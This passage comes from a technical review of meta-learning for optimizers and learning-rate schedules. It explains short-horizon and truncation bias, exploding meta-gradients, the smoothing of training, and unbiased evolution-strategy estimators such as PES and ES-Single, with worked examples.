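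The sum of the truncated gradients was anti-correlated with the true gradient, so following the sum tended to make the optimizer worse. Averaging over more segments would not help, because the error is systematic.

Metz and colleagues also tested whether the result depended on the method that applied the meta-gradients. They had used Adam for this too, and Adam rescales gradients, which could let many small gradients outweigh a few large ones. They repeated the experiment with four configurations of Adam and two of SGD. All six showed a similar bias with short segments, although some runs with high meta-learning rates diverged.

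A designer can tell whether a low learning rate comes from a shortened objective or a truncated gradient by varying the horizon while differentiating through complete runs, then varying the truncation length while keeping the horizon fixed. A first check that takes less compute is to start meta-training from a setting known to be good, as Metz and colleagues did. If meta-training moves away from that setting and the full-run loss rises, something is wrong with the objective or the gradient.

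### How weak meta-training hides the bias

That check works only if meta-training is strong enough to change the learning rate substantially. Micaelli and Storkey (2020), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons*, found that competitive results from short-horizon methods often relied on hand-tuned starting values and a very low meta-learning rate, which kept the learning rate from shrinking. If each meta-update can change the learning rate by at most 0.1 percent, the rate will still be within about 10 percent of its starting value after 100 updates. If a person chose that starting value well, the result will look good whatever rate the meta-objective favours.

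Micaelli and Storkey removed these aids by starting every learning rate at zero. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, for about 500 steps on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The learned rates were always too small with a one-step horizon. Using the whole run as the horizon removed this bias. With a separate rate for each step, meta-training then worked on MNIST but produced unreasonably high rates on SVHN because the meta-gradients were too noisy. Sharing each rate across about 50 neighbouring steps reduced the noise, and the resulting schedule could beat a reasonable cosine schedule on SVHN.

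Safeguards in practical tools can also mask the bias. *Dynamic Learning Rate Scheduling based on Loss Changes Leads to Faster Convergence* (2025) presents GreedyLR, which adjusts the learning rate in response to changes in the loss, and tests it on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Despite its name, GreedyLR does not set the rate to minimize the loss after the next step. It also uses warmup, cooldown, smoothing and a lower limit on the rate. That limit alone would prevent the collapse that Wu and colleagues saw, so good results with GreedyLR are weak evidence against short-horizon bias.

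### Schedules without a learning rate

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) showed in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* how a learned optimizer can follow a schedule without receiving the step count. They built optimizers from recurrent networks whose only input was the gradient, and trained one for each of four tasks, including linear regression and training a convolutional network with 82,250 weights on MNIST.

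To find the effective learning rate, they fixed the optimizer's internal memory, plotted its update against the gradient and took the slope where the gradient is zero. For plain SGD, this slope is the learning rate. They then supplied a gradient of zero at every step and let the memory change by itself. In the optimizers for linear regression and MNIST, the effective rate rose and then fell, as in a schedule with warmup and decay, even though the optimizers received no information about training progress. The other two optimizers had no clear schedule.

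The memory starts away from its resting state and gradually moves towards it. This movement does not directly affect the weights, but the memory's position determines how strongly the next gradient will change them. The memory thus works as a clock, and meta-training sets its speed. In most of these tasks, a run took at most a few hundred steps. On a much longer run, the optimizer would probably stay at its final rate once the memory reached its resting state. It could still respond to the gradients, since Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found that large gradients lower the effective rate.

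Removing the step count therefore does not protect against premature decay. When Metz and colleagues removed it from their learned optimizer in 2019, performance changed little, which could mean that the optimizer tracked training time in another way or that it hardly needed a schedule. Measuring the effective rate at zero gradient can help show which explanation is right. A designer can meta-train the same architecture at several horizons and compare the effective rates step by step, as Wu and colleagues did with exponents.

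### Larger and newer networks

Most of these tests used small networks on MNIST, and none of the runs was long by current standards. Micaelli and Storkey went somewhat further, training a 16-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for about 10,000 steps. They compared their whole-run method with hypergradient descent, which updates the learning rate after every step, and averaged the results over eight repetitions. The whole-run method matched the best settings known for this problem, while hypergradient descent's final test accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower.

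*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) supports the claim that gradient-based meta-training can find good schedules when the horizon is right. Training started with a poor constant learning rate on CIFAR-10. After 50 meta-updates, using exact gradients through complete training runs, the resulting schedule matched the best of more than 1,000 schedules from a grid search. The experiment did not include a short-horizon comparison, so it can't measure the bias, but it shows that following meta-gradients does not always make the learning rate collapse.

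For language models, the closest experiment to a horizon sweep is in *Hybrid Quantum Selection of Learning Rates in Language-Model Training* (2026). From each of three checkpoints in a training run, the paper continues training with 16 learning-rate profiles and ranks them by held-out loss after various numbers of steps. The one-step ranking was unstable across checkpoints, and the rankings after 10 to 150 steps agreed with the 200-step ranking far better than it did.

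These results do not establish that ten steps are enough. The comparison stops at 200 steps, before the end of training, so the 200-step ranking is itself a short-horizon result. The rankings from 10 steps onwards also come from the same continued runs, which makes them more likely to agree, and the study uses a single random seed.

Some short comparisons hold up in language-model training. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* compares warmup lengths in a 100-million-parameter model before and after 5,000 steps of decay. The ranking mostly stayed the same after the decay, and where it changed, longer warmups moved up. In the noisy quadratic, by contrast, Wu and colleagues found that the ranking of constant learning rates reversed. A likely reason for the difference is that the warmup runs all had the same peak rate. They were therefore at the same learning rate when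 compared before the decay, so they had similar amounts of noise and differed mainly in lasting progress. Early comparisons are riskier when the candidates' current learning rates differ.

Comparisons made before the final learning-rate decay can also mislead when the candidates are different optimizers. According to *Survey of Optimizers* (2026), an optimizer that tolerates a high learning rate can lead while the rate is constant, while one that adapts to the variance of the gradients may gain more from the final decay. None of these language-model studies meta-trains a schedule at several horizons and then runs each result to the end, so they do not show how large the bias would be for meta-learned schedules.

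Learned optimizers still do badly on long runs. Huang and colleagues meta-trained the small per-weight network described earlier on tiny image tasks, then used it to train a vision transformer on ImageNet for 50,000 steps. The transformer reached 32.1 percent accuracy, compared with 74.0 percent using AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Accuracy rose to 75.2 percent when they changed meta-training to resume from late stages of earlier runs and to have the learned optimizer imitate a hand-designed one at first.

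Imitation may account for much of this gain, so the gain does not isolate the effect of the horizon. In a separate test on a 30-million-parameter language model, imitation alone brought a substantial improvement. Adding the resumed runs lowered the loss further, and their advantage grew later in training, as expected if the original optimizer had seen too little of the late stages.

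## What goes wrong with truncated and full-length meta-gradients

After choosing the right horizon, a designer still has to compute the gradient of the meta-objective. Backpropagating through short segments of the run can give a gradient that points in the wrong direction. Backpropagating through the whole run gives the correct gradient, but it is often too large, too small or too erratic to use in meta-training.

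### The effect of each segment on each later loss

An optimizer's parameters act at every step of a run, so changing them has many separate effects. Vicol and colleagues keep these effects apart by treating the parameters used at each step as a separate copy, with all copies equal in value. One copy per segment is enough here. If $\theta_i$ is the copy used in segment $i$ and $L_j$ is the total loss in segment $j$, the effects in a run of three segments form a triangular table:

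| | Loss in segment 1 | Loss in segment 2 | Loss in segment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in segment 1 | $\partial L_1/\partial\theta_1$ | $\partial L_2/\partial\theta_1$ | $\partial L_3/\partial\theta_1$ |
| Parameters in segment 2 | 0 | $\partial L_2/\partial\theta_2$ | $\partial L_3/\partial\theta_2$ |
| Parameters in segment 3 | 0 | 0 | $\partial L_3/\partial\theta_3$ |

The zeros are there because an update can't affect losses that came before it. The true meta-gradient is the sum of the whole table:

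$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \sum_{j}\sum_{i\le j}\frac{\partial L_j}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Truncated backpropagation treats the weights at the start of each segment as constants, so it computes only the diagonal terms, which are the effects of each segment's updates on the loss in that same segment. A run of $N$ segments has $N(N+1)/2$ possible effects of a segment on itself or a later one, and only $N$ of them are on the diagonal. For a run of 100,000 steps in segments of 50, that is 2,000 out of about two million.

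A case with two segments and a single parameter $p$ is enough to reverse the sign. Let the losses be

$$L_1 = p_1, \qquad L_2 = -3p_1 + p_2$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the copies of $p$ used in the two segments. The diagonal entries are 1 and 1, and the entry off the diagonal is $-3$. The true gradient is $1 - 3 + 1 = -1$, so meta-training should raise $p$. The truncated gradient is $1 + 1 = +2$, so meta-training lowers it. Lowering $p$ by 0.1 reduces the loss by 0.1 in each segment directly, but it also hands the second segment worse starting weights, which costs 0.3.

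If $p$ is a learning rate, the two direct effects correspond to less noise and the third to lost progress. This pattern explains why Metz and colleagues saw learning rates drift lower in 2019 when they used short segments.

### When truncation does little harm

The missing entries matter little if the influence of each update fades quickly. In *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018) work out when this happens. In their version, only the final loss counts. They run all $T$ inner steps, then backpropagate through only the last $K$.

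Suppose that the inner optimizer is gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$, and that the curvature lies between some $\mu > 0$ and $1/\alpha$ in every direction. Each step then shrinks any earlier change to the weights by a factor of $1-\alpha\mu$ or less. After $K$ steps at most $(1-\alpha\mu)^K$ of the change is left, and adding up everything that truncation omits gives the bound

$$\text{error} \;\le\; \frac{(1-\alpha\mu)^K}{\alpha\mu}\; G\, B$$

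where $G$ is the size of the final loss's gradient with respect to the weights, and $B$ is the largest direct effect that the meta-parameters have on any one omitted update. The bound falls exponentially with $K$, but how fast depends on the shallowest direction. If $\alpha\mu$ is 0.1, the factor $(1-\alpha\mu)^K$ is about 0.005 after 50 steps. If $\alpha\mu$ is 0.001, it is still 0.95.

Shaban and colleagues tested the method on a linear digit classifier with half the training labels wrong. Meta-training learned a weight for each of the 5,000 training examples, using clean validation data to identify the mislabeled ones. Each inner run lasted 100 steps. Backpropagating through one step gave a test accuracy of 87.5 percent, five steps gave 88.05 and all 100 gave 88.33. The two truncated versions took about half as long as the full one. They did not converge to a point where the true gradient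 was zero, but truncation lowered accuracy only slightly.

Another experiment by Shaban and colleagues separates truncation from a short horizon. The task was to recognize handwritten characters from one example each, and each inner run had 50 steps. After 15,000 meta-updates, backpropagating through only the last step of each run gave 97.7 percent accuracy, and backpropagating through the last ten gave 97.8. Shortening the run itself to a single step gave 96.6. The error in the gradient fell exponentially with $K$, the number of steps backpropagated through, when a penalty pulled the weights towards a centre, which adds curvature in every direction, but not without the penalty.

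Researchers have since applied truncation to language models. *PERK* (Chen, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) trains models to absorb a long document by taking gradient steps on it at test time. To save memory, it backpropagates through only the last few of those steps.

Leaving the early steps out of the gradient calculation can improve the gradient. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) considers inner runs that converge to a single solution, where the aim is to find how that solution changes with the meta-parameters. If each iteration multiplies the distance to the solution by $\rho$, the paper's bound on the derivative's error contains the term $k\rho^{k-1}$ after $k$ iterations. With $\rho = 0.99$, this term grows for about 100 iterations before it starts to fall. Omitting the early iterations helps because their derivatives are taken far from the solution.

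Neither result helps much with tuning a learning rate. Changing the weight on a training example moves the minimum, and the last few steps are enough to show in which direction. The learning rate doesn't move the minimum, so the derivative that Mehmood and colleagues want to estimate would be zero. It changes only how fast the run approaches the minimum, which depends on every step.

The earlier example with a steep, noisy direction and a shallow, noiseless one makes the difference concrete. Suppose the rate is constant at 0.1 for 1,000 steps and the objective is the final loss. The recursion for the expected loss gives these derivatives with respect to the rate:

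| Direction | Through all 1,000 steps | Through the last 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Steep, noisy | 0.277 | 0.277 |
| Shallow | −1.353 | −0.068 |
| Total | −1.076 | 0.209 |

In the steep direction, the effect of an update fades within a few dozen steps, so the last 50 steps account for the entire penalty from noise. In the shallow direction, all 1,000 steps contribute equally, so the last 50 account for a twentieth of the benefit. Following the truncated gradient would therefore lower the learning rate, even though the full gradient would raise it. Meta-training with the truncated gradient would settle at a rate of about 0.034 instead of the best constant rate, 0.175, and the final loss would be four times as high. The objective here covers the full horizon, so truncation alone causes the error.

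### How long unrolls explode or vanish

Longer segments fill in more of the table, and a single segment as long as the run fills in all of it. But the entries far from the diagonal are products of many factors. For plain gradient descent, the derivative $u_t$ of the weights with respect to the learning rate follows the recursion given earlier, which one can rearrange as

$$u_{t+1} = (I - \alpha H_t)\,u_t - g_t, \qquad u_0 = 0$$

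The first few values show the pattern:

$$u_1 = -g_0, \qquad u_2 = -(I-\alpha H_1)g_0 - g_1$$

$$u_3 = -(I-\alpha H_2)(I-\alpha H_1)g_0 - (I-\alpha H_2)g_1 - g_2$$

Each step multiplies everything already in the sum by another factor of $I-\alpha H$ and adds a new gradient. After $T$ steps, the derivative of the final loss is

$$\frac{d\ell_T}{d\alpha} = -\,g_T\cdot\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{T-1}(I-\alpha H_j)\Big)\,g_i$$

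with the latest factor on the left of each product. The effect of the first update on the final loss passes through $T-1$ of these factors. If they tend to stretch vectors, the term grows exponentially with the length of the run, and if they shrink them it fades exponentially.

On a quadratic with one direction, curvature 1 and a starting distance of 1, the weight after $T$ steps is $(1-\alpha)^T$. The final loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^{2T}$ and its derivative is $-T(1-\alpha)^{2T-1}$. After 100 steps these come to:

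| Learning rate | Final loss | Derivative with respect to the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3.1\times10^{-61}$ | $-1.2\times10^{-58}$ |
| 1.9 | $3.5\times10^{-10}$ | $7.8\times10^{-8}$ |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 2.1 | $9.5\times10^{7}$ | $1.7\times10^{10}$ |

Every derivative has the right sign to move the learning rate towards its best value of 1, but the sizes are useless. With a meta-learning rate of 0.01, one meta-update would change a learning rate of 2.1 by more than a hundred million. It would leave a learning rate of 0.5 unchanged, because single-precision arithmetic rounds $10^{-58}$ to zero.

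In this example the meta-gradient explodes only at learning rates where training diverges, and a designer could avoid those rates. A neural network's loss, however, has negative curvature in some directions, where the factor $1-\alpha h$ is above one at any learning rate. The meta-gradient can therefore explode even when training does not diverge.

### What theory says about tuning a step size

*Guarantees for Tuning the Step Size using a Learning-to-Learn Approach* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) proves that, on a quadratic with any number of directions, the meta-gradient is exponentially small in the number of steps at any learning rate below $2/h_{\max}$, where $h_{\max}$ is the largest curvature, and exponentially large above it. This happens even though the final loss is a strictly convex function of the learning rate, with a single minimum.

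To fix this, Wang and colleagues minimize the logarithm of the final loss, divided by the number of steps. In the one-direction example, this objective is $2\log|1-\alpha|$ plus a constant, with derivative $-2/(1-\alpha)$. The derivative is $-4$ at a learning rate of 0.5 and about 1.8 at 2.1, regardless of the number of steps. With at least two different curvatures, no constant rate brings the loss exactly to zero, and Wang and colleagues prove that the derivative stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of steps. Gradient descent on the new objective converges to the best learning rate.

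Ordinary backpropagation still can't compute this gradient reliably, because it computes the loss and its derivative separately, then divides the derivative by the loss. After 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.5, both are around $10^{-600}$, so even double-precision arithmetic rounds them to zero and the ratio is undefined. For a quadratic, one can cancel the common factor by hand before dividing. With that formula, a 20-direction problem with 80 inner steps converged within 300 meta-updates. With standard backpropagation in TensorFlow, the learning rate often stayed at its starting value because the meta-gradient was "not a number". No such formula is known for neural networks.

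Wang and colleagues also show that a low learned rate is sometimes correct. In linear regression with fewer examples than dimensions and very noisy labels, meta-training with the training loss as the meta-objective gives a learning rate that does not depend on the length of the run, and the model fits the noise. When the meta-objective is instead the loss on separate validation data, the best rate is inversely proportional to the number of steps, which in effect stops training early. A designer who compares horizons using validation loss may therefore find that longer horizons give lower rates, the reverse of short-horizon bias. With plenty of data, the difference between the two objectives largely disappears.

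### From two minima to chaos

A quadratic has only one minimum. When a loss has several, a small change to the optimizer can send the run to a different one, and no rescaling of the gradient helps with that. Metz and colleagues illustrated this in 2019 with a single weight and the loss

$$\ell(w) = (w-4)(w-3)\,w^2$$

This function has a shallow valley at $w = 0$, where the loss is 0, and a deeper one near $w = 3.57$, where the loss is about $-3.1$. The hill between them peaks at a loss of 8.6. Each run starts at $w = -1.2$ and uses gradient descent with momentum, and the momentum setting is the only meta-parameter.

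With little momentum, the weight settles in the shallow valley. With somewhat more, it rolls over the hill into the deeper one. With more still, it swings back and forth between the two before settling in one. After a few steps, the loss varies smoothly with the momentum because the runs have not yet separated. After many steps, nearly every run sits at the bottom of one of the valleys, so the loss is close to either 0 or $-3.1$ and jumps between them at certain momentum values. The meta-objective is almost flat except at these jumps, where it is very steep. A designer whose current setting leads to the shallow valley gets a meta-gradient close to zero, which doesn't indicate that a little more momentum would reach the deeper one.

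The large factors come from the curvature at the top of the hill. It is about $-12.7$, so with plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, the distance between two runs passing close to the top grows by roughly 13 percent per step. Metz and colleagues found the same near-discontinuities when they varied the learning rate instead of the momentum.

Networks behave similarly. In one experiment, a two-layer network was trained with Adam for 40 steps at each of 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, with the same starting weights and batches. The weights followed nearly the same path at first and then spread out, ending in drastically different models even though the highest rate was only 1 percent above the lowest.

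This sensitivity to tiny changes is what defines a chaotic system, and Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, trace the problem to chaos in general. They write any repeated process as a state $s$ that a function updates at each step. In a training run, the state is the model's weights together with any memory the optimizer keeps. The derivative of a late loss with respect to the parameters then contains the product

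$$\prod_{i} \frac{\partial s_i}{\partial s_{i-1}}$$

whose factors, the Jacobians, measure how a small change in one state alters the next. For plain gradient descent, each Jacobian is the familiar $I-\alpha H$. If the eigenvalues of the Jacobians all have size below one, the product stays under control. If some are typically above one, it tends to grow exponentially.

Metz and colleagues tested this on a learned optimizer, the small per-weight network from the 2019 work, which trained a two-layer digit classifier on a fixed batch. The meta-objective was the average logarithm of the loss. Along a line through the optimizer's parameters, it was smooth for short runs but had both smooth and jagged stretches for long ones. Taking logarithms solves the problem on a quadratic but was not enough here. They chose the line from ten candidates because it showed the instability clearly, and many random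 directions were flat, so the plot does not show how common jagged stretches are.

Averaging the meta-objective over small random changes to the optimizer's parameters made it look smooth, but did not improve the gradients from backpropagation. Their variance grew only modestly with the length of the run at some parameter settings, but exponentially at others. Averaging over N gradient samples only divides the variance by N, so where the variance grows exponentially, the number of samples needed to control it does too.

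They also tried the usual remedies on a different problem, teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk by backpropagating through 400 steps of physics. Full-length gradients failed completely despite an extensive search over settings, and so did clipping, which caps the size of the gradient. With short truncations, the robot typically learned to lunge a short distance and stay on its feet. Only a narrow band of intermediate truncation lengths produced a walk. The lunge resembles short-horizon bias because it makes a quick gain but no further progress. The experiment also suggests that a truncation length can strike a good compromise between bias and exploding gradients, but finding it takes a search. The same length may not suit another problem or a later stage of meta-training.

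### Making training smooth enough

The instability can be avoided. In the robot experiment, multiplying the controller's initial weights by 0.01 brought the largest eigenvalues close to one and kept the gradients from exploding. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues take this approach much further in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. They argue that exact gradients through long runs are usable if one first changes the training procedure so that its outcome varies smoothly.

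The REPLAY algorithm reduces the memory needed to backpropagate through a full training run. It divides the run into $k$ parts and stores only the state at the start of each. Working backwards, it re-runs one part at a time, divides that part again, and repeats this until it holds $k$ consecutive states to backpropagate through. Each re-run must reproduce the original exactly, so all the randomness has to be fixed. For a run of $T$ steps, REPLAY stores about $k\log_k T$ states and takes $1+\log_k T$ times as many training steps as a normal run. With 10,000 steps and $k=10$, it stores about 40 states instead of 10,000 and takes five times as many steps.

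The exact gradients were of little use at first. In standard training routines they often came out infinite. Engstrom and colleagues therefore devised a test of smoothness that requires no meta-gradients:

1. Train the model three times, with no change to the meta-parameters, with a small change in a random direction, and with twice that change.
2. For each weight in the final model, check whether the second half of the change moved it in the same direction as the first half.
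3. Average the agreement over all weights, counting those that moved most more heavily. The score runs from −1 to 1.

A high score means the effect of a small change predicts the effect of a slightly larger one, which is what gradient descent relies on. The paper uses the score to compare variants of a small image classifier. Wider layers, normalizing before each activation function instead of after, and scaling down the network's output all made training smoother, with a small loss of accuracy. Meta-gradients worked better on the variants with higher scores.

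With these changes, meta-gradients solved several problems with very many meta-parameters. On DataComp, a competition for choosing training data for image-and-text models, the method's gain over the previous best entry was about as large as that entry's gain over no selection. Selecting instruction data for the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma raised its score on a reasoning benchmark from 35.2 to 36.7 percent, where an earlier selection method had brought no gain. In a data-poisoning test, altering 2.5 percent of the training images lowered a classifier's accuracy from 92 to 78 percent, while the best earlier attack lowered it only to 91 percent.

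The poisoning test also shows that a gradient through a modified training procedure can be informative about the ordinary one. When Engstrom and colleagues put the same altered images into a standard training run, without any of the smoothing, accuracy fell from 92.8 to 82.6 percent, so most, though not all, of the effect carried over.

The evidence for learning rates is weaker. Meta-updates that used only the sign of the meta-gradient produced the schedule that matched a large grid search. This avoids the scale problem in the one-direction example, where the meta-gradients had the right signs but the wrong sizes. Engstrom and colleagues themselves advise against using the method to tune a few well-studied settings, since a grid search can run in parallel and meta-updates must run one after another.

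Engstrom and colleagues did not try a learned optimizer, which would be harder. Backpropagating through training takes two to three times the operations of an ordinary backward pass, at higher numerical precision and without the specialized software that speeds up normal training. Moudgil's group used 100,000 meta-updates. If each update took five runs' worth of steps, as in the 10,000-step example, that would be half a million training runs, not counting the backward passes. Smoothness would also be harder to ensure, because Engstrom and colleagues could check a fixed training procedure once, but meta-training a learned optimizer changes the procedure at every meta-update. According to Metz and colleagues, optimization generally moves a system towards unstable regions, so a learned optimizer that is smooth at the start may not stay smooth.

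Other groups have used the method, mostly to choose or create data. *GUILD* (2026) uses REPLAY to estimate how much each demonstration contributes to a robot's performance. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) uses meta-gradients as a reward for a model that writes training text. Its theory assumes SGD, but in its experiments the method worked only when Adam trained the target model, even for a single step. The choice of inner optimizer can therefore determine whether a meta-gradient is useful.

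At larger scale, some of the same researchers have partly gone back to segments. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn how heavily to weight each example when training reward models, which predict the answers people prefer. Finding the best weights is computationally infeasible, so they approximate them. Depending on the experiment, they either differentiate through complete runs or divide each run into 10 or 20 segments and update the weights after each one, which cuts the compute per update by a factor of 10 or 20. Segments of one or a few steps significantly harmed the results, which they suggest may explain some earlier failures of data weighting. A twentieth of a run was long enough for them, but example weights change where training ends up, so a learning rate or a learned optimizer may well need longer segments.

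## Unbiased meta-gradients from short segments

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many random draws equals the gradient it estimates. Evolution strategies handle jagged meta-objectives better than backpropagation does because they compare losses instead of differentiating them. Persistent evolution strategies (PES) extend them so that a designer can update the optimizer after every short segment without truncation bias.

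### Smoothing the meta-objective

Over a long run, the meta-objective can become so jagged that its slope at one point reveals little about the surrounding region. Smoothing replaces the value at each point with an average over random points nearby:

$$\tilde L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[L(\theta+\epsilon)\big], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The perturbation $\epsilon$ has one random component for each of the optimizer's parameters, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each component.

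In the earlier example with two valleys, the loss after a long run drops from about 0 to about −3.1 at the momentum that just carries the weight over the hill. If the momentum is 0.01 below this threshold and $\sigma$ is also 0.01, then 16 percent of perturbed runs get over the hill. Raising the momentum by 0.001 increases this to 18 percent and lowers the smoothed loss by about 0.08, so the smoothed objective slopes clearly towards the deeper valley.

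The standard deviation $\sigma$ determines how far the smoothing reaches. At five standard deviations below the threshold, only about one perturbed run in 3.5 million would cross it, so the smoothed objective is nearly flat too. A larger $\sigma$ reaches further but blurs out good settings that occupy a narrow range. Metz and colleagues used 0.1 for their learned optimizers in 2019, while *Celo* (2025) used 0.01.

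### Estimating the gradient from pairs of runs

The smoothed objective is a weighted average of $L$ over all parameter settings, and the weights form a bell curve centred on $\theta$. Moving $\theta$ changes the weights but not the losses. The logarithm of the bell curve's density has the derivative $\epsilon/\sigma^2$ with respect to its centre, which gives

$$\nabla \tilde L(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\epsilon\, L(\theta+\epsilon)\big]$$

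One perturbed run therefore provides an unbiased estimate, but a very noisy one. If the loss is 2.3 everywhere and $\sigma$ is 0.01, the true gradient is zero, yet each component of the estimate has a standard deviation of $2.3/0.01 = 230$. Since $-\epsilon$ is just as likely as $\epsilon$, the designer can run both and average the two estimates:

$$\hat g^{\text{ES}} = \frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma^2}\big[L(\theta+\epsilon) - L(\theta-\epsilon)\big]$$

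Where the loss is constant, the difference is now exactly zero.

This is the usual form of ES. Its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the run, and separate machines can handle separate pairs. It also works for objectives without a useful derivative, such as classification accuracy.

The main weakness of ES is that its variance grows with the number of parameters, $P$. If the loss is linear in $\theta$ with gradient $g$, a pair gives the estimate $\epsilon(\epsilon\cdot g)/\sigma^2$, which has mean $g$ and variance $(P+1)\|g\|^2$ summed over parameters. The variance is high because each pair measures the slope in only one random direction, which is mostly unrelated to the gradient. For the 197-parameter optimizer described earlier, the typical error from one pair is 14 times the length of the gradient. Averaging over about 200 pairs reduces the error to the length of the gradient.

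ES on complete runs has no truncation bias, but it allows only one meta-update per run. Truncated ES works on one segment at a time. It perturbs the optimizer's parameters, compares the resulting losses, discards the perturbed models and continues from the weights that the unperturbed optimizer reaches. Each perturbation affects the loss only in its own segment, so on average truncated ES gives the diagonal of the earlier table of effects, as truncated backpropagation does.

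### Mixing ES with backpropagation

Backpropagation can also estimate the gradient of a smoothed objective. The designer perturbs the parameters, backpropagates through the resulting run and averages the gradients over many perturbations. In 2019, Metz and colleagues computed both this estimate and the ES estimate from the same perturbed runs. Because both have the same average, any weighted mean of them does too. They chose weights inversely proportional to the variances, $v_{\text{bp}}$ and $v_{\text{es}}$:

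$$\hat g = \frac{\hat g_{\text{bp}}/v_{\text{bp}} + \hat g_{\text{es}}/v_{\text{es}}}{1/v_{\text{bp}} + 1/v_{\text{es}}}$$

Early in meta-training, the variance of the backpropagated gradient was about five orders of magnitude lower than that of ES, so backpropagation received almost all the weight. Later it was about twenty orders of magnitude higher, while the variance of ES had stayed roughly constant, so the mix relied almost entirely on ES.

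The two-valley example suggests why the variances can differ so much. If the final loss drops by 3.1 across a very narrow range of momentum values, backpropagation returns a huge slope inside that range and almost none outside it. Halving the width of the range halves the chance of landing in it but doubles the slope there, so the average stays the same and the variance roughly doubles. Longer runs can narrow the range exponentially. ES compares only the final losses, so the width of the range hardly affects its variance.

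Metz and colleagues used this mix to meta-train an optimizer with about 1,000 parameters for small convolutional networks. The mix was more stable and gave better results than either estimator alone. On most of 100 new problems of the same type, the resulting optimizer beat a version of Adam with eight tuned settings. The mix doesn't reduce truncation bias, so they also had to lengthen the segments during meta-training. Each sample takes two forward and two backward passes, and the backward passes need memory for every step in the segment.

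### Persistent evolution strategies

PES removes the truncation bias by keeping the perturbed models and continuing to train them in the next segment. The weights at the start of a segment then still carry the effects of earlier perturbations, and the estimator has to give those perturbations their share of the later losses. Vicol and colleagues derived it in four steps, which take the following form for a run of $N$ segments:

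1. Give each segment its own copy of the parameters and perturb the copies independently, by $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_N$. The ES estimate for copy $i$ is $\epsilon_i L/\sigma^2$, where $L$ is the total loss of the perturbed run.
2. Add up the estimates for all copies, since the true meta-gradient is the sum of their effects. The result is $(\epsilon_1+\dots+\epsilon_N)L/\sigma^2$.
3. Split $L$ into the losses $L_1,\dots,L_N$ of the segments. A perturbation can't affect a loss that came before it, so the product of $L_j$ with any later perturbation averages zero. Drop those products.
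4. What remains is one term per segment, in which the loss multiplies the sum of the perturbations so far:

$$\hat g^{\text{PES}} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\xi_j L_j, \qquad \xi_j = \epsilon_1+\dots+\epsilon_j$$

Each term depends only on what happens up to the end of its segment, so the designer can use it for a meta-update as soon as the segment ends. With paired runs, the term becomes $\xi_j(L_j^+ - L_j^-)/(2\sigma^2)$, where $+$ and $-$ mark the runs with added and subtracted perturbations.

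For each pair, the program stores two inner models and a running sum of perturbations. In each segment, it draws a new perturbation $\epsilon$ and adds it to the sum. It then trains one model for $K$ steps with $\theta+\epsilon$ and the other with $\theta-\epsilon$, and multiplies the difference in their losses by the sum. Both models and the sum carry over to the next segment and reset only at the end of the run. If only the final loss matters, the program can replace each step's loss with its change since the previous step, because these changes add up to the final loss.

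The earlier two-segment example, with losses $p_1$ and $-3p_1+p_2$, shows how PES differs from truncated ES. The true gradient is −1. With $\sigma=1$, half the difference between the paired losses in the first segment is $\epsilon_1$ for both methods. In the second segment, it is only $\epsilon_2$ for truncated ES, which starts from unperturbed weights. For PES it is $-3\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$, which PES multiplies by $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$. The squares average one and the cross terms average zero, so this product averages $-3+1=-2$, the full effect of $p$ on the second loss.

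Over both segments, truncated ES returns $\epsilon_1^2+\epsilon_2^2$, with an average of +2 and a variance of 4. More averaging only makes it more certain to point the wrong way. PES returns

$$-2\epsilon_1^2 - 2\epsilon_1\epsilon_2 + \epsilon_2^2$$

which averages −1, as it should, but has a variance of $8+4+2=14$. It takes 56 pairs to bring the standard deviation of the PES estimate down to half the size of the gradient.

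### One perturbation for the whole run

Much of this noise comes from drawing a new perturbation in every segment. Vicol, Kolter and Swersky (2023), in *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single*, instead draw one perturbation at the start of a run and keep it until the end. Each segment's loss then multiplies that single perturbation, and no running sum is necessary:

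$$\hat g^{\text{Single}} = \frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(L_j^+ - L_j^-\big)$$

This is the formula for ES on complete runs, except that the terms become available one by one. Li, Harrison and colleagues independently developed essentially the same method, which they called noise reuse, in *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies* (2023). Both groups also describe estimators between the two extremes, which draw a new perturbation every few segments.

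In the two-segment example, the half-differences are $\epsilon$ and $-2\epsilon$, so ES-Single returns $\epsilon^2-2\epsilon^2=-\epsilon^2$. This estimate has mean −1 and variance 2, a seventh of the variance of PES. It is never positive, so even a single pair gives the right direction.

| Estimator | First segment | Second segment | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated ES | $\epsilon_1^2$ | $\epsilon_2^2$ | +2 | 4 |
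| PES | $\epsilon_1^2$ | $(\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2)(-3\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2)$ | −1 | 14 |
| ES-Single | $\epsilon^2$ | $-2\epsilon^2$ | −1 | 2 |

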